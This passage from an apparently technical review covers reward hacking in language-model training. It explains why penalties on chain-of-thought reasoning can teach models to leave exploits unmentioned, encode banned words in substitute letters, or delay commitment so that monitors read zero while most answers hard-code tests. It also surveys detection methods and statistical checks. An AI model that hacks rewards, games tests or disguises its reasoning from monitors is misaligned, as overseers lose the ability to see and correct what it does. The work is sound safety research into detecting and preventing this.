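The penalty can reduce exploitation at first, but it can then reinforce an exploit the model doesn't mention far more than any honest answer. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, eight honest and eight that openly use the exploit. Under GRPO, the honest answers have an advantage of +1 and the exploits −1, so exploitation falls. If the model doesn't mention the exploit in one of those eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 3.5, while the honest answers have only 0.16 and the open exploits −0.69.

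Screening on the reasoning doesn't avoid this. If developers drop the seven open exploits from the update, the silent one has an advantage of about 2.8 and the advantage of the honest answers falls to −0.35.

### Exploits that the model has to write down

A penalty on reasoning works if the model cannot carry out the exploit without writing about it. This rules out the silent exploit in the table, so silent honest work scores highest, with 1 point compared with 0.5 for the open exploit. The penalty must also exceed the exploit's advantage over honest work, which is 2 points in this example.

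For many exploits, written reasoning probably helps but isn't necessary. If a successful exploit earns 3, a failed one earns nothing, and honest work earns 1, then a silent attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 3p on average. This is more than honest work earns whenever p is above one third, so the penalty can fail even if the model is much worse at the exploit without written reasoning.

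METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, discusses a Google DeepMind paper that found reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Complicated exploits are more likely than simple ones to need reasoning. Test overwriting does not need it, since the model that Wong and colleagues trained learned it without any chain of thought.

The penalty also works only if it detects the model's written reasoning about an exploit. A model that needs to write about the exploit may be able to use wording that the penalty doesn't detect.

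### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small in-house training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

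For illustration, if there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have seen a 61% drop and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

However, the 26% refers to characteristics of solutions, so it may not be a count of hacks. One hack could have several of these characteristics, and an honest solution could have one by chance. The rise in silent hacks doesn't depend much on this figure. If the total had stayed at 100, silent hacks would still have risen from 11 to 36, and their number would have stayed constant only if the total had fallen by 69%.

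Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's thoughts were hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from only one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking features, because training on an exploitable reward often increases hacking even without a penalty on the reasoning.

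Silence can also have other causes. In the loan experiment, the agent concealed the forbidden characteristic even without a penalty for mentioning it.

At the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have been useful. But the penalty had made such a monitor less reliable without any sign that it had reduced the hacking.

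### Training under a ban on certain words

Skaf and colleagues recount earlier research in which banning mentions of a particular exploit removed the reasoning about it, but the exploit continued. They wanted to know whether the model was working out the exploit internally while writing something irrelevant, or still writing its reasoning in a form that the monitor did not detect. They call the second kind of reasoning steganographic, but only if the model relies on the disguised words. The difference matters for monitoring because a better monitor may be able to decode disguised reasoning but cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

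The experiments used small models trained on three tasks in which written reasoning greatly improves performance. The models earned a reward for correct answers and lost some of it whenever their reasoning contained a banned string. None of the tasks contained an exploit, and the banned strings were ordinary words and symbols that the models normally used to solve them.

The first task showed the kind of displacement Yudkowsky described. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to multiply two numbers, and when the researchers banned the asterisk as a multiplication sign, it wrote "times". They banned that and several other strings, and it switched to a dot. They then banned about 70 symbols and synonyms that another language model had suggested, and Qwen used a nearly identical character that was not on the list.

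In the second task, the same model tracked a coin through a series of flips, with the words "heads" and "tails" banned. In a successful run, it replaced them with two letters that had no obvious connection to either word. To check whether the model was using these letters to track the coin, the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's state.

| Start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
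|---|---|
| Nothing added | 98% |
| Label for the first flip, without a letter | 98% |
| Label and the first code letter | 56% |
| Label and the second code letter | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%. The label alone made no difference, so the drop came from the letter. The model was still reasoning in writing and using what it wrote, but a check for the banned words would have found nothing.

The third task tested whether a model learns individual substitutes or a general habit of substitution. GenPRM-7B answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and the researchers penalised it for writing the characters' names. Its performance dropped as the names disappeared, then recovered as it began to use substitutes such as initials and nicknames. When it read stories with names that had never appeared in training, it sometimes replaced those too, and its use of real names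 settled at an intermediate level.

A ban on a few phrases could therefore affect more of a model's reasoning than developers intended. Skaf and colleagues suggest that penalising something trivial, such as swearing, might teach a model to disguise reasoning about more serious matters. They did not test this, and disguising an intention to cheat is very different from disguising names in a story.

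The researchers also designed the experiment to favour disguised reasoning. In the multiplication and coin tasks, they penalised very short responses to stop the model from abandoning its reasoning, and they introduced the bans in stages after it had begun to learn the task. A model with a simple exploit could just leave it out of its reasoning. The monitor searched only for exact strings, and a person or a language model would easily recognise what most of the nicknames and initials stood for.

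Finding an arbitrary code was also difficult, and only one of three seeds in the coin task succeeded within six hours of training. The model learned faster when the prompt told it which code to use, or when the researchers added successful coded answers to the updates. Chance features of the prompt can help too. In early runs of the story task, an instruction to give the final answer in lowercase led the model to write names in lowercase, and the penalty did not detect them.

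### How well models control their written reasoning

Training can reinforce only what a model samples, so a model that struggles to leave things out of its reasoning will take longer to discover exploits that its reasoning doesn't mention. Researchers measure the ability to leave things out by asking models to omit specified content while they reason.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests on frontier models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better at leaving out what they are told to leave out, but they struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. This is the best current argument that a penalty would not quickly make long reasoning useless to a monitor.

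Models from different developers vary in how well they can control their reasoning. In October 2026, Vincent Cheng noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more control on the CoTControl benchmark than any newer model. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, scored higher than OpenAI's. A model's overall strength and release date therefore don't fully determine how much control it has, so developers have to measure it for the model they intend to train.

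These tests are limited evidence about penalties because they measure whether a model can follow an explicit instruction. AISI also has no figures on how common such omissions are in ordinary use. A penalty can train a model to stop mentioning an exploit without any instruction or deliberate control, as long as some answers happen not to mention it. In Google's run, 11.2% of hacks were silent at the start. If each hack is silent independently at that rate, a group of answers containing eight hacks has about a 61% chance of including at least one silent hack.

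A second ability, solving problems without writing down any working, determines whether an exploit needs written reasoning. AISI tested models on mathematics problems under this restriction. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The test did not involve exploits, but a model that can do this much mathematics without writing probably needs to write down fewer exploits too.

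AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a wider decline in monitorability. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Ordinary development can also make models harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's ability to control its reasoning. Some architecture changes, and better text prediction in the first stage of training, improve a model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a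 model is to monitor, but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous draganover, collects further evidence that models do more work without writing it down as their text prediction improves.

A penalty might therefore suppress an exploit in one model, because that model has to write it down to carry it out, but fail in its successor. Developers who rely on this need for written reasoning have to test for it again in each new model, for example by checking how often the exploit succeeds when the model cannot reason in writing.

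### Training models to admit exploits

Developers can instead teach a model to mention exploits. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this before reinforcement learning, using a method they call verbalization fine-tuning.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a cue changed Llama's answer and its reasoning left this out, another model took the reasoning Llama had written for the same question without the cue and edited it to acknowledge the cue. They used the reasoning written without the cue because a cue often distorts the reasoning that follows it. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited examples.

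This preparation used two kinds of cue. The researchers then trained the model with a faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and only that answer earned a reward. On the other 10%, the correct answer earned the reward. They measured the results on five kinds of cue that the preparation had not included, and compared the method with two alternatives, no preparation and consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues.

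The main measure was the share of all answers that were undetected hacks:

undetected hacks = (1 − mention rate) × rate at which cues determine the answer.

| Preparation | Mentions before RL | Mentions after RL | Undetected hacks before RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

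After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so none of the preparations stopped the exploit, but verbalization fine-tuning made it visible. Consistency training left the fewest undetected hacks before reinforcement learning and the most afterwards, so a developer who chose between the methods before that stage would have picked the wrong one.

The model without preparation mentioned its hacks about as rarely after training as before. The formula for a KL penalty would predict this if hacks with and without a mention earned the same reward, since their ratio would stay the same. The rise from 43% to 94% needs another explanation. Turpin and colleagues think that once a model tends to mention cues, reasoning about them becomes an easier way to learn the exploit. Writing down the cue probably makes the model more likely to follow it, so answers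 that mention the cue earn the reward more often.

The effect also extended to three kinds of cue that the researchers left out of both the preparation and the reinforcement learning in a second experiment. The models still learned to follow these cues about 70% of the time. Undetected hacks made up 15% of answers after verbalization fine-tuning, compared with 63% without preparation.

The admissions became less informative as training went on. In early ones, the model often named both the answer the cue suggested and the answer the evidence supported. Later ones mostly took the form "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", so a reader couldn't tell what the model would have answered without the hint. By the end, the model mentioned a cue almost every time. This was accurate because it also followed a cue almost every time, but the same habit could produce many false alarms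 in a setting where the model answered honestly more often.

The method teaches a model to discuss exploits, which might help it find some that it would otherwise have missed, if finding them requires written reasoning. This experiment doesn't test that risk, because its cues were simple enough to exploit without written reasoning and every model found them. The judge that counted admissions also had a description of the cue to look for, which a developer could not provide for an unknown exploit.

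Turpin and colleagues suggest using the admissions to find and fix the fault in the reward before retraining, or to reject flagged answers once the model is in use. They warn against penalising the admissions during training. That penalty would again make the silent exploit the best option in the two-by-two table, and it could undo what the preparation had achieved.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

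In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (December 2026), Bakker and Anwar present evidence that developers can restore a model's reasoning after damaging it. Their method adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitor or labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't directly reward the model for getting past a monitor.

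They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to hide things from a monitor that penalised it, and one had been trained on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three, and also in models with undamaged reasoning, where monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

The result for the model that had trained against a monitor matters most here, because it suggests that the damage from a penalty need not be permanent. However, mutual information does not by itself guarantee that people can read the reasoning. The two code letters in the coin task were very informative about the model's answer, but a reader who didn't know the code would have learned nothing from them. Developers who reward mutual information still need to test the reasoning with an independent monitor.

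### What the laboratories state

Google states the clearest rule, which is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's announcement of its safety work on the model, gives the accidental run as an example of why.

The closest thing to a joint position comes from Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They recommend only that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. A developer could follow this advice and still decide that the benefits of a penalty outweigh the harm to monitoring.

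OpenAI describes the ability to monitor its models as a central part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It says it has relied on written reasoning "so far", but that monitoring can also use actions or internal activations. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. If they do, one practical reason not to penalise the reasoning becomes weaker, but a penalty still wouldn't remove the reward for an exploit that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

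Google penalised its model's reasoning by accident, so a rule against doing this also requires checks on the training software. Any model or program that contributes to the reward could put the same pressure on the reasoning if it receives the full transcript. Developers can prevent this by removing the reasoning before passing the transcript to any scorer.

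## Checking whether exploitation stopped or changed form

Every process constraint gives developers a number to watch, such as the divergence from the reference policy, the step scores or the share of answers that a monitor flags. Training acts on that number as well as on the model's behaviour, so the number can improve while the exploit continues, as mentions of hacking did in Google's accidental run. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the constraint. They can collect it in five steps:

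1. Before training, fix a measure of the true objective that training never sees.
2. Compare the constrained run with an unconstrained run and with a run on the same task without the loophole.
3. Repeat the runs with several seeds.
4. Continue training well past the point where unconstrained runs begin to hack.
5. Search the outputs for new exploits as well as the known one.

The measure comes first because every later comparison depends on it. Developers who choose it after seeing the results can easily pick one that makes their constraint look effective.

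### The same score with 9% or 94% hacking

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test per problem, and two hidden tests measured the true objective. The main exploit was to hard-code the visible test's answer.

Two of their monitors rely on the assumption that a model using a shortcut settles on its answer early. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had found this pattern in a small model that solved 50 school mathematics problems with and without a hint containing the answer. They cut off its reasoning at various points, made it answer immediately, and checked whether the forced answers matched its final one. The model typically settled on its final answer after 3% of its reasoning with the hint, compared with 73% without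 it.

Zhou and Tao turned this measurement into a penalty. One version cuts the reasoning at five points and the other only at the 25% mark. The score is the share of forced programs identical to the final program, so a score of 1 means the model had already settled on its answer. Training penalises answers that score above the average for their group of eight.

The third monitor was a probe on the model's activations. Before using any monitor in training, the researchers tested it on 256 stored answers from an unmonitored run, half of them hacks. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored 0.775, the five-point monitor 0.751 and the one-point monitor 0.732, all above the required 0.65.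 A language model judge scored 0.505, and the researchers did not train against it.

The table shows the six runs with early-commitment penalties after 120 steps. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the visible test and fails a hidden one. The last column gives the step at which hacking took over, meaning that fewer than 10% of answers passed the hidden tests for five steps in a row.

| Monitor | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Hacking took over |
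|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | Not by step 120 |
| Five-point | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | Step 40 |
| Five-point | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | Step 96 |
| One-point | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | Step 54 |
| One-point | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | Not by step 120 |
| One-point | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | Not by step 120 |

The six runs used two monitors, and runs with the same monitor differed only in their seed. All six had a median score of zero, but their rates of hacking ranged from 9% to 94%, and varied almost as widely among runs with the same monitor. The mean score was no better a guide to how much hacking occurred. With the one-point monitor, the run dominated by hacking had a mean of 0.020, lower than the 0.127 and 0.154 of the other two.

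An honest model can score zero because there are many ways to write an honest program, and a forced program rarely matches the final one exactly. A hacking model can also score zero by delaying its decision. In one five-point run, all 128 sampled answers began with nearly the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks still hard-coded the visible test. The training rules required at least 200 characters of reasoning, which left room for this filler. The penalty also compares answers only with each other, so it always favours later commitment, whether or not the work is honest.

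In the three runs with less hacking, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the other three runs. Zhou and Tao also read 90 failed answers from the less-hacked runs and judged 88 to be genuine attempts with mistakes.

### A probe read at the wrong position

The activation probe failed for a different reason. In the offline test, the researchers read it at the end of the model's code. During training, their software first added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, with a fixed reply of "yes", and read the probe after that. The score at this position was about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step onwards, so the penalty was almost the same for every answer and couldn't discourage hacking. All three probe runs ended with hacking rates of 95% to 97%.

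These runs suggest an easy precaution, running the actual training code on stored hacks and honest answers to confirm that their scores differ. A score that starts at its minimum, before training could have changed it, is more likely to come from a fault in the monitor than from good behaviour. The runs don't show how well a working probe would do.

### Measuring the true objective

Hidden tests can miss exploits and reject legitimate solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems with test files they could read and edit, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's Claude Code produced seven solutions that passed the visible tests by hard-coding or by a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem. The hidden tests caught four of the seven and also rejected two legitimate solutions.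 Legitimate solutions that failed hidden tests each failed only one, so failing several is stronger evidence of hacking.

Zhou and Tao's two hidden tests per problem are a fairly weak check because a program that hard-codes enough cases could pass both. Developers can write more tests, but they also need to read a sample of the solutions that pass.

A language model judge can help with this reading. In *EvilGenie*, the best judges made no mistakes on the clearly specified problems, although these included only 12 confirmed cases of hard-coding or heuristics. However, the agents had not trained against a judge in that experiment, and Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge can also lower the accuracy of others.

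When the loophole is a leaked answer, developers can replace it with a wrong one to see whether the model copies it or still gives the correct answer by solving the problem.

Hacks inflate the pass rate if the loophole is open during the evaluation, but they can't be counted if it is closed. Wu and Tang therefore measured the hacking rate when the model had write access to the tests and the solve rate when it didn't.

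Developers can also make a hidden measure less reliable by checking it too often. If they try 30 penalty settings and keep the one with the best hidden score, they have selected for that score, including its errors. A second hidden measure that they use only once, at the end, avoids this problem.

### Comparison runs

An unconstrained run shows whether the model would have found the exploit at all, and a run without the loophole shows how much the model could have learned without cheating. For example, the true reward under trusted directions was informative because true reward fell to zero under ordinary training on the same problems.

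Zhou and Tao had one unmonitored run, in which 98% of final answers were hacks, and no run without the loophole. Their probe had almost no effect, so the three runs that used it can count as unmonitored too. Hacking then took over in all four unmonitored runs and in three of the six with early-commitment penalties. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time if the penalties had no effect. The experiment shows convincingly that a zero score is compatible with heavy hacking, but it doesn't establish that the penalties reduced hacking.

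It also can't rank the two penalties, because with three runs each, even three successes against none would give a p-value of 0.1.

### How much a few clean runs can establish

Suppose hacking takes over in a fraction p of all runs with a given setup. The chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs:

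p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A constraint can produce three clean runs even if it fails more often than it works. Screening with exact labels looked successful in three runs, but hacking later broke out in four of ten longer ones. If the failure rate is 40%, three runs will all be clean 22% of the time.

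The bound is on how often training runs end in hacking, so sampling more answers from one run doesn't tighten it. If 128 answers from a trained model contain no hacks, that model's hacking rate is probably below 2.3%, but the next run may still end in hacking.

The bound also covers only the conditions that vary between runs. Zhou and Tao's seeds changed the starting weights of the trainable part of the model and the sampling of answers, but every run used the same problems in the same order. Clean runs with this setup would be weak evidence about training with the problems in a different order.

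Measurements such as average true reward need to be repeated too, because a few runs can agree closely by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from three seeds and 20 seeds on eight simulated control tasks. On two of the tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs happened to agree and the other 17 did not.

### How long to continue training

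In Zhou and Tao's experiment, hacking took over as early as step 28 and as late as step 96. A developer who stopped at step 90 would have counted one more run as a success. The three runs that remained mixed at step 120 could have changed later. Early in training, on average, 83% of the answers in those three runs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones. By the last 20 steps, the figure was still 83% in one run but had fallen to 74% and 76% in the other two.

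The rate of hacking before training poorly predicts how long a trial must be. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when hacks reached at least half of the answers. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point, and the timing varied considerably between repeats of the same setup. An estimate of the typical onset from five real runs had an error of about 24% when compared with five further runs of the same setup.

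Their simulator was more accurate, with an error of 11%. It tracks the probability that an answer to each problem is correct, a hack or neither, and learns from earlier runs how each update changes those probabilities. Ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model were enough to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model. Developers could use such a forecast to decide how long a trial should last. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems, with the hacks already labelled, so it can't predict when an unknown exploit will appear.

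Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem can make hacking start earlier, probably because a rare exploit has more chances to appear. A small pilot with few samples may therefore go longer without hacking than the full-scale run that follows. Four problem orderings that the researchers chose with the simulator's help also delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four standard ones. A developer who introduces a constraint and a new problem order together therefore can't tell which of them caused a delay.

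The best practice is to extend constrained runs to a multiple of the time hacking takes to appear without the constraints. Wong and colleagues, for example, extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps. Developers should also evaluate at many points, because Wu and Tang's models nearly stopped hacking for about 15 steps before starting again.

### Searching for unlisted exploits

An environment can be used for years before an agent finds an exploit in it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the computer game NetHack. The agent learned to take a drug that made it hallucinate, so that something next to it appeared as the Oracle and the reward check passed. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit.

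Developers can send an agent to look for exploits before training, as in *MiMo-V2.6*, or look for unusual behaviour afterwards. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for the second approach. The tool splits each agent's work into single actions, has a language model summarise them without the details of the task, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group of runs has many more actions than the others. A person reads examples from those areas and decides whether they are a problem.

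In Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code, the tool highlighted a cluster of commands that searched the project's history. The agents were copying the original code, which was still there. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The researchers had also shown a judge a similar command from another benchmark, and it classified the command as a routine step until they told it what to look for.

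The tool also saved reading time. On a set of tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, a reviewer following its suggestions found a confirmed hack after reading about 4 actions, compared with 91 when choosing actions at random.

Zhong and colleagues compared finished models and benchmarks, but the same method could compare a constrained run with one that had no access to the loophole. Comparing two runs that both had access could miss an exploit, because it won't stand out if it is equally common in both.

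### Measuring reasoning effort

With some methods, researchers can look for signs of a shortcut without knowing what it is. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues measure how early a partial chain of thought is enough to earn the reward. They cut the reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and plot the average proxy reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The score is the area under this curve. It is 0.9 if forced answers earn the reward 90% of the time at every cut, and at most 0.1 if they earn nothing until the last tenth of the reasoning. The researchers treat an answer as suspicious if its score is above the average for the model before training.

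They tested the method on models that had learned to use leaked answers, and compared it with monitors, which were language models that read the full reasoning. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In mathematics the method came close to 1, while the monitors levelled off near 0.7. In programming the method scored about 0.6 and the monitors scored below 0.1.

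The method can also help identify the loophole. When about a quarter of the mathematics problems leaked their answers, the researchers grouped the model's responses by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model correctly identified the problem ID as the source of the leaked answers. This failed when the researchers grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

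The method can't measure a model that skips its reasoning, as one small model did, and it is less suitable for multiple-choice questions, which a model can often guess. If the model already hacks before training, the threshold will be too high. The method will probably also miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the real task.

Wang and colleagues warned against using the score as a penalty because they expected training to produce hacks that succeed only with the full reasoning. Zhou and Tao based their penalties on a closely related score, and their models learned to delay the exploit in this way. The score is useful as a check only while it isn't used in training.

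### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, examine how training on an answer would change the model, rather than the answer's text. For each answer, they compute the weight change that would make it more likely, using small sets of weights added to five layers, and compress the result into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. They sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer (a language model in the experiments) reads the 16 most typical answers in each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

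On logic questions and programming problems, the fingerprints had an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the reasoning-effort score. In mathematics, they also worked earlier in training, before hacking had become common. Their accuracy dropped once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, they would probably be less accurate when hacks are very rare, as they should be under a successful constraint.

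The researchers also used fingerprints to select training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, removed the suspicious ones and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows true accuracy, which they measured by replacing the leaked hints with wrong ones.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole removed | 48.4% | 36.5% |
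| No intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early, before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned after reasoning-effort filter | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned after fingerprint filter | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In mathematics, the fingerprint filter combined with early stopping did 31 percentage points better than no intervention. Stopping early accounts for 25 of those points, and the filter beat random selection by only 5. Without the extra comparisons, a developer would have credited the filter with most of the gain from stopping early. A gap of 11 points to the loophole-free run remained.

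### Detectors built from prompted hacks

Developers often need examples of hacking before they have a model that has learned to hack, and the easiest way to get them is to ask a model to cheat. According to Zhou and Tao, Li and colleagues showed in April 2026 that monitors trained on such prompted hacks may miss hacking that reinforcement learning produces. Wong and colleagues did not test prompted hacks, but their biography probe, trained on data from outside the biography task, had a similar problem. It caught a much smaller share of the hacks that emerged during the model's training than of the examples it was meant to flag in its own data. Shen and colleagues used only prompted shortcuts in their hint experiment, so their results don't show how well the method detects exploits that a model learns in training.

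A detector that accurately flags prompted hacks is worth trying, but developers should test it again on hacks from an unconstrained training run. A detector that passes this second test could still miss hacks under a constraint, which may push the model towards exploits that the unconstrained run never used.

### Interpreting the results

| Observation | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
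| A monitor separates stored hacks from honest answers | It works on those answers, read in that way | That it will work on the answers training produces |
| The penalised score falls to zero | Training has reduced what the monitor measures | That hacking has fallen |
| The penalised score is at its minimum from the first step | The monitor may be faulty | That the model behaves well |
| The known exploit disappears | The model has stopped using that exploit for now | That no other exploit has replaced it |
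| The score falls when someone rephrases the answers | Part of the reward came from wording | That the rest of the reward was deserved |
| True accuracy is higher than in an unconstrained run | The whole procedure helped | Which part of it helped, or that hacking stopped |
| True accuracy matches a loophole-free run | Any remaining hacking has little measurable cost | That there are no rare exploits, or none that pass the hidden tests |
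| Three runs stay clean | The failure rate is probably below 63% | That failure is rare |
| A run stays clean until it ends | Hacking did not take over by that step | That it would not take over later |
| Forced early answers earn little reward | The model probably isn't using an easy shortcut | That it isn't using an exploit that needs long reasoning |
| A search finds no new exploit | That search could not find one | That a stronger model could not find one |
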